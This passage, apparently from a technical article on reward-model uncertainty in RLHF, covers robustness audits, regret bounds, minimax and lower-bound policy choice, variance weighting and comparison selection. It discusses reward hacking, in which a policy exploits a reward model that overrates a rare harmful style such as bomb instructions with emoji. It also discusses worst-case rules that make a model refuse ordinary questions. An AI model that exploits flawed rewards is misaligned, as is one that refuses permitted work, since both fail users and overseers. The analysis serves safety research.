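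The researchers counted 21 of 26 reward models as failing on chat prompts. Synonyms and translation caused the most problems. The models were fairly stable on mathematics and code, but much less stable on chat and safety. These failures don't necessarily change which response scores higher, since a fall in the predicted preference from 95% to 90% also counts.

Zang and colleagues then checked whether these weaknesses affect policies. They chose five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly. For each one, they trained one policy on ordinary prompts and another on altered prompts and responses, and asked GPT-5 to compare the two. When a reward model had done worse in the audit, its second policy tended to do worse against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes probably makes the relationship look stronger than it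 would be among typical reward models. Even so, they trained separate policies for each of the ten reward models, which a test of a policy finding requires.

Robustness to altered inputs doesn't imply robustness across the near-optimal set. The fitted optimum in the worked example would pass this audit perfectly as long as the changes left each response's helpfulness and safety the same, but other near-optimal models would still score the harmful answer higher. Conversely, every near-optimal model may favour a refusal in English but not in translation.

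The two tests work best together because the result of an input audit may itself vary between reward models. One Skywork reward model built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had no significant drops on chat prompts, while one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had significant drops for eight of the ten changes. The two differ in both size and base model, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. A developer could run the same audit on every draw from the near-optimal set and report the range of results.

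### When the set is too large for any finding to hold

The strictest claim can be impossible to satisfy if the model class is flexible enough. When each response has its own score and no chain of comparisons connects the harmful answer to the refusal, some model that fits the data perfectly will score the harmful answer higher. Critics could fairly object that a test every reward model fails can't help anyone choose between them.

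A finding can hold even when the set is unbounded, because it fails only if the set extends far enough in the direction that reverses it. If the safer response had won all four safety comparisons, the set would have no upper limit on w_s, but every model within 1.92 of the lowest loss would still reward safety.

A finding that fails depends on something other than the labels, such as the prior or the model class. That choice may be reasonable, but the developer has to defend it and show what happens under alternatives. In the worked example, changing the prior turned "the refusal scores higher" from probably false to probably true. The developer should also report the tolerance at which each finding first fails, which is 0.52 for "safety is rewarded" but only 0.004 for "the refusal scores higher".

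Varying the model class matters most when the class may be wrong. Fisher and colleagues simulated data with a curved relationship and fitted only straight-line models. When the curve was moderate, the range across near-optimal models usually covered the true reliance, and did so more reliably than a standard confidence interval. With a stronger curve, both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the errors worse because both intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. A similar risk arises if all the reward models tested share one base model, because the test could completely miss the differences in values that Christian and colleagues traced to base models.

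A violating model also shows which labels to collect next. In the worked example, the search finds models that score the harmful answer above the refusal, and annotators never compared those two responses. If annotators compared them 15 times and preferred the refusal 12 times, every model within 1.92 of the new lowest loss would score the refusal higher. Reaching the same result with only the existing kinds of comparison would take about 3,700 labels of each kind.

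## What can be guaranteed for the whole set and how to choose a policy

A developer may have to train a policy even though some near-optimal reward models pass a safety test and others fail it. It would help to have a guarantee that any reward model with low enough error leads to an acceptable policy. Without one, the developer needs a rule for choosing a policy while several reward models remain possible.

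### Low error does not guarantee a good policy

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when such a guarantee exists. They measure a reward model's error by how far its scores are from the true reward function R, on average over the distribution of prompts and responses in the data:

error = average of |r(x, y) − R(x, y)| / (max R − min R).

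They measure how badly a policy does by its regret:

regret = (best policy's reward − this policy's reward) / (best policy's reward − worst policy's reward).

Regret compares a policy's average reward under the true reward function with the averages for the best and worst possible policies. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. For a chosen error limit ε and regret limit L, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with error up to ε leads to a policy with regret below L. The distribution is unsafe if even one reward model within the error limit leads to a policy with regret of L or more, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

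Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. It can refuse (true reward 1), give plain instructions (0), or give the same instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space (0). One in 1,000 responses in the data uses the emoji. A reward model that scores the first two responses correctly but scores the emoji answer 2 has an average error of 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. A policy that maximises this reward model's score always gives the emoji answer, so its regret is 1.

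The general proof works the same way. For any policy with regret of at least L whose outputs have a total probability below ε in the data, we can construct a reward model that scores those outputs high enough to make the bad policy come out best and keeps the true rewards for everything else. Its error stays within the limit because those outputs are so rare in the data.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that if every response has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error limit ε makes the distribution safe. In the emoji example, ε has to be below 0.001, because scoring the emoji answer above the refusal adds at least that much error. More generally, the error limit that guarantees safety shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response, which is extremely small for a language model because it can write so many different responses.

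A better mix of data can't always help. If there are 100 harmful styles of answer, at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less, because their shares can't add up to more than 100%. So with ε fixed at 0.01, every possible data distribution is unsafe.

These results limit the average error, which makes the problem look worse than a limit on the summed loss would. In a million comparisons, the emoji answer would appear about 2,000 times, and a reward model that scored it above refusals would far exceed a tolerance of 1.92 on the summed loss. But a style used once in 10 million responses would probably not appear at all, and then no check on the training data could exclude a reward model that overrates it.

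The KL penalty in RLHF provides some protection. Fluri and colleagues prove that, if the starting policy can be improved on under the penalised true reward, a small enough error guarantees that training will improve it. But the penalty doesn't remove the original problem. Suppose the starting policy refuses half the time, gives plain instructions almost all the rest of the time, and uses the emoji once in 10 million responses. The table shows what it would take for the trained policy to give the emoji answer 99% of the time:

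| Penalty | Score the emoji answer needs | Average error this adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Just over 1 | 0.0000001 |
| β = 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.0000002 |
| β = 1 | 21 | 0.000002 |

As an answer becomes rarer, the score it needs to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability. Very rare answers therefore remain a problem at any β. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for preference data sampled from the starting policy. The data distribution is unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that is unlikely enough under that policy. They expect real language models to meet this condition.

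These theorems show that a harmful reward model can exist within the error limit, but not that training will produce one. It would be strange for a network to learn to score everything correctly except one odd style, although jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) often exploit similar gaps. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

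### Choosing for the worst case

Since low error guarantees so little, a developer could choose a policy by asking how badly it would do under each reward function that might be the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a rule. Let x be whatever the developer has to choose, such as a policy or a prediction, and let loss(r, x) be the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward function. The rule is to choose the x that minimises

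the largest value of loss(r, x) over every r in the feasible set.

A minimax choice is the policy whose worst-case loss across the candidate reward functions is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback, because it is the smallest loss the developer can guarantee with the feedback available. If it is too high, the developer needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee. This measure improves on testing whether all the candidates lead to the same policy, because two candidates may favour different policies that are almost equally good under both, and then the ambiguity hardly matters.

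In a demonstration of the minimax rule, a simulated person, Alice, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a ball, a square and a triangle lying on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true answer is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, left answers from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. When the quantity being estimated is a single number, the minimax choice is the midpoint of the possible range. Here that is 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the feasible set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

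The same calculation applies to the near-optimal set in the worked example. At a tolerance of 1.92, the refusal's lead over the harmful answer is between −2.0 and 3.1 points. The midpoint, about 0.6, has a worst-case error of about 2.6, compared with 3.0 for the fitted optimum's estimate of 0.10.

Suppose a policy refuses with probability q. If refusing is better by 3.1 points, the policy loses 3.1 × (1 − q) on average. If the harmful answer is better by 2.0 points, it loses 2.0 × q on average. These losses are equal at q = 0.61, so the minimax policy refuses 61% of the time and loses at most 1.2 points on average. Always refusing could lose 2.0 points, and always complying could lose 3.1.

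Few developers would want a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request 61% of the time. The minimax calculation mixes refusal and compliance because it uses only the fitted scores to measure how bad each mistake is, and the labels barely constrain those scores. A developer who believes that harmful compliance is worse than wrongful refusal has to add that belief to the loss function.

### The best reward function may not fit the data

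Developers normally train a policy by giving it a reward function, so they might look for the single reward function that leads to the best worst-case result. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this reward function may lie outside the feasible set. Their proof uses three actions and two candidate reward functions, which could describe a chatbot like this:

| Response | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
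| Refuse | 1 | 0 |
| Answer in full | 0 | 1 |
| Give general safety advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy trained on candidate 1 always refuses, and loses one point if candidate 2 is correct. Training on candidate 2 has the opposite risk. Always giving safety advice loses only half a point in either case. But neither candidate, nor any weighted average of them, scores safety advice highest, because refusing or answering in full always scores at least as high. To train a policy that reliably gives safety advice, the developer needs a reward function that the feedback rules out.

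As far as Lazzati and Metelli know, all other work in this area looks for a reward function inside the feasible set. For a developer, the result means that checking loss on the preference data is the right way to decide which reward models count as evidence about a safety finding, but this check can exclude the best reward model for training.

The gain from a minimax choice depends on how the developer measures loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the minimax choice can at best halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary candidate, as it did in the road experiment. For policies, the gain can be much larger. Suppose all the candidates score refusing at least as high as complying, and one scores them equally. A policy trained on that candidate might always comply, which could be very bad under the others. Training on a reward function that scores refusing strictly higher avoids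 any loss under all of them.

### Averages, minimums and lower bounds

Most practical methods combine the scores from a sample of reward models into one score per response and train the policy on it. The simplest way is to take the mean, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that this does not remove errors the reward models share. A more cautious developer could use the lowest score any model in the sample gives the response, or a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated score minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

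In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give a theoretical argument for using the lower bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. They draw an ellipsoid around the fitted weights that probably contains the true weights, and choose the policy whose lowest average reward, over all weights in the ellipsoid, is highest.

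Ignoring the uncertainty can provably lead to a worse policy. In a problem with four possible responses, a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of comparisons. The shortfall of the lower-bound policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Rare responses cause trouble because a response that appears in only one comparison, and happens to win it, gets the highest score the model allows. Its lower bound stays low because a single label is little evidence.

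More generally, they prove that the lower-bound policy's shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ and apart from a small regularisation term, at most

C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) × (how poorly the data cover the best policy).

Here d is the number of weights, C is a constant and γ is a number that falls quickly as the permitted range of scores widens. The last factor largely resolves the problem that Fluri and colleagues raise. When a policy simply maximises a fitted reward, the data have to cover every bad response well enough to expose an inflated score. Maximising a lower bound instead only requires data that cover the good responses, because the bound lowers the score of any response that is rare in the data.

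The guarantee is weak in the worked example. With scores between −5 and 5, γ is about 1/150. For the example's 104 comparisons and two weights, the square root is about 33 at 95% confidence, more than three times the range of scores. The method also can't be applied directly to a neural network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest penalizing movement away from the starting policy instead, but the emoji example shows that a KL penalty can't protect against a sufficiently rare response.

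Marking down uncertain responses is not the same as avoiding harmful ones. The table below applies several rules to the worked example, with scores measured against a response that is neither helpful nor safe:

| Score used | Refusal | Harmful answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted optimum | 1.10 | 0.99 | Refusal |
| Mean of the ABC sample | 0.83 | 0.99 | Harmful answer |
| Optimum minus one standard deviation | −0.06 | 0.77 | Harmful answer |
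| Lowest score in the near-optimal set | −0.95 | 0.57 | Harmful answer |

The cautious rules rank the harmful answer above the refusal because the harmful answer's score is based on 100 labels and the refusal's is based on four. A developer who adopts a lower bound to make a system safer could make it less safe wherever safety labels are scarce.

The outcome also depends on the reference response, because comparing lower bounds against a reference favours keeping it unless the evidence against it is strong. The refusal could score as much as 2.0 below the harmful answer, and the harmful answer could score as much as 3.1 below the refusal. The lower bound therefore favours complying when the harmful answer is the reference and refusing when the refusal is.

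Zhu and colleagues include such a reference in their method. Without one, the undetermined constant for each prompt can make the bound infinitely wide. They suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference. For dangerous requests, a refusal is a better reference because the policy then complies only if every reward model in the set scores compliance higher than refusal.

### Weighting by variance

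Banerjee and colleagues, whose ten reward models gave such different scores to the same responses, use the variance of the scores in the penalty instead of subtracting it from the reward. Their policy maximises

average reward − β × average of [σ²(x, y) × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

The extra term σ² is the variance of the estimated score. The policy can move freely towards responses whose scores are well established, but is penalized more for moving towards responses whose scores are uncertain.

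A simulation with three possible responses illustrates the idea. The worst response has the least certain score, so random error often makes it look like the best. Over 1,000 simulated sets of scores, a policy that ignored the variance did worse 39% of the time than the starting policy, which picked at random. With variance weighting, the figure fell to 0.15%. That would be 1.5 cases out of 1,000, so it presumably comes from a fitted curve rather than a count. The simulation's conditions are ideal for variance weighting, because the developer knows each variance exactly and the most uncertain response is also the worst.

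In the worked example, the refusal has the most uncertain score, with a variance of about 1.33, compared with 0.05 for the harmful answer. If the starting policy refuses 1% of the time and β is 0.05, ordinary RLHF on the fitted scores raises the refusal rate to 7.5%, while variance weighting raises it to only 1.8%. Variance weighting keeps the trained policy closer to the starting policy, so it makes a system safer only if the starting policy is already reasonably safe.

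Banerjee and colleagues give a solution for this objective in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/(βσ²(x, y))). This formula can't be exact, because adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes the formula's result whenever the variances differ, but doesn't change which policy maximises the objective. Their experiments used the objective itself, so this error doesn't affect them.

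If each estimated score equals the true reward plus an independent Gaussian error with mean zero, a variance-weighted policy is provably no more likely than an ordinary one to do worse than the starting policy. Real reward models break this assumption because their errors are not independent. For example, a reward model that overrates lists does so in many responses. An error shared by the whole ensemble also does not show up in the variance.

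The results on language models are encouraging but limited. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with each method. They used their ten reward models for the scores and a larger reward model as the true reward. Ordinary training produced a policy worse than the starting one in 29% of runs, compared with 5% for variance-weighted training. In six other tests, language models supplied a range of plausible scores for each response. Variance weighting reduced the share of policies that did worse than the starting one from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in one of the weakest. Average rewards were about the same for both methods in all seven tests.

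In those six tests, the researchers drew the training score at random from the range and used the middle of the range as the true reward, so the errors were independent and centred on the truth by design. The tests also provide little evidence about safety, because the prompt they show for eliciting the ranges is about the aesthetic value of a text.

### Does caution block useful answers?

A near-optimal set can be so wide that some reward model in it gives a low score to almost any useful answer. Critics can fairly object that a policy chosen for the worst case would then refuse ordinary questions, leaving people without answers they needed. Banerjee and colleagues similarly concede that ignoring uncertainty may yield a policy with higher reward when the estimated rewards are close to the true ones.

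Part of the answer is to minimise the worst regret instead of maximising the worst reward. Suppose a refusal scores 0, and the near-optimal reward models give an answer these scores:

| Question | Lowest score for answering | Highest score for answering | Choice by worst reward | Choice by worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual dose of a common painkiller | −1 | 4 | Refuse | Answer |
| How to make a nerve agent | −10 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |

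A policy chosen only by its worst-case reward refuses both questions, because answering either one could score below 0, the score for refusing. Choosing by worst-case regret also takes into account what a refusal gives up. Refusing the painkiller question could lose 4 points and answering it could lose only 1, so answering is better. Refusing is better for the nerve agent question, where answering could lose 10 points and refusing only 1.

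This doesn't fully answer the critics, because the result still depends on the most extreme reward models in the set, and therefore on the tolerance. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probability distribution over reward functions. A developer who has a posterior can minimise the average loss instead, but when labels are scarce the result can depend heavily on the prior, as in the worked example. A reasonable compromise is to keep the worst-case rule for requests where a mistake could cause severe and irreversible harm, and use the average for everything else. Better labels reduce the conflict in both cases, because they shrink the set and leave fewer extreme reward models in it.

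### Collecting comparisons that shrink the set

Suppose the developer in the worked example collects 20 more safety comparisons and the safer response wins 15 of them. It has now won 18 out of 24, so the win rate is still 75% and the best-fitting w_s is still 1.10. But at a tolerance of 1.92, the range of w_s narrows from [−0.95, 4.1] to [0.23, 2.11]. Every near-optimal model now rewards safety, and this holds for tolerances up to 3.14, compared with 0.52 before.

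The new labels do much less for the claim that the refusal scores higher. The refusal's lead now ranges from about −0.9 to 1.2 points, and the claim still fails at a tolerance of only 0.02. The developer would have done better to ask about a pair on which the near-optimal models disagree:

| Pair to compare | Share of the original near-optimal area on each side | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful or less helpful response | 100% and 0% | 1 |
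| Safer or less safe response | 85% and 15% | 26 |
| Refusal or harmful answer | 60% and 40% | 27 |

The coverage score follows Zhu and colleagues' suggestion to compare the two responses whose difference in features is least represented in past comparisons. It ranks the comparison between the refusal and the harmful answer first, but barely ahead of another safety comparison. The split between near-optimal models separates these two comparisons much more clearly.

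If annotators had instead compared the refusal with the harmful answer 20 times and preferred the refusal 15 times, both findings would hold:

| Labels | Range of the refusal's lead | Does every model reward safety? | Does every model score the refusal higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 104 comparisons | −2.0 to 3.1 | No | No |
| 20 more safety comparisons, 15 won by the safer response | −0.9 to 1.2 | Yes | No |
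| 20 direct comparisons, 15 won by the refusal | 0.1 to 2.0 | Yes | Yes |

The result depends on the answers. If the refusal had won only 11 of the 20 direct comparisons, the second finding would still be unsettled.

An annotator's choice can reveal more about which reward model is right when the models agree on the better response than when they disagree. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and one predicts that annotators will prefer a refusal to another response 49% of the time, while the other predicts 51%. The models disagree about which response is better, but one annotator's choice provides only about 0.0003 bits of information about which model is right. If they instead predict 60% and 95%, they agree that the refusal is better, but one choice provides about 0.14 bits. Many methods for choosing comparisons maximise this quantity, called the expected information gain.

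Information about the reward model can still be useless for the question at hand. In the second case, the refusal scores higher whichever model is right. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) therefore let the developer define when two reward functions agree. Their algorithm draws pairs of reward functions from the current posterior. For each possible question and each possible answer, it gives more weight to pairs in which both functions predict that answer. It then asks the question whose answer should leave the reweighted pairs agreeing most on average. For a safety test, two reward models could count as agreeing if they rank the same response first on every prompt in the test.

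They compared this with information gain on three tasks in which the learned reward had to work in a new setting:

- a synthetic task with 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the new setting;
- a simulated robot arm that learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and then a different model of arm that had to use the same reward;
- comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, followed by comments from one on philosophy.

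The method of Ellis and colleagues learned rewards that transferred better on all three, by up to 85% on their measures. However, a program simulated every human answer, and the reward functions had few parameters. They leave deep neural networks to future work. A developer could try the same approach with an ensemble of reward models in place of the posterior, but would miss any question on which all the models happen to agree.

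Choosing from a list of existing pairs also can't reveal problems with responses nobody thought to include, such as the instructions with cat emoji. Ellis and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Wilde and colleagues in 2020, that creates the responses as well. It looks for two plausible reward functions whose best responses would each score badly under the other, and a person then compares those two responses. If one near-optimal reward model overrates the emoji answer and another doesn't, annotators would compare the emoji answer with a refusal. The drawback is the compute required, because the developer must find the best response under each reward function, which for a language model could mean training a policy for every candidate reward function.
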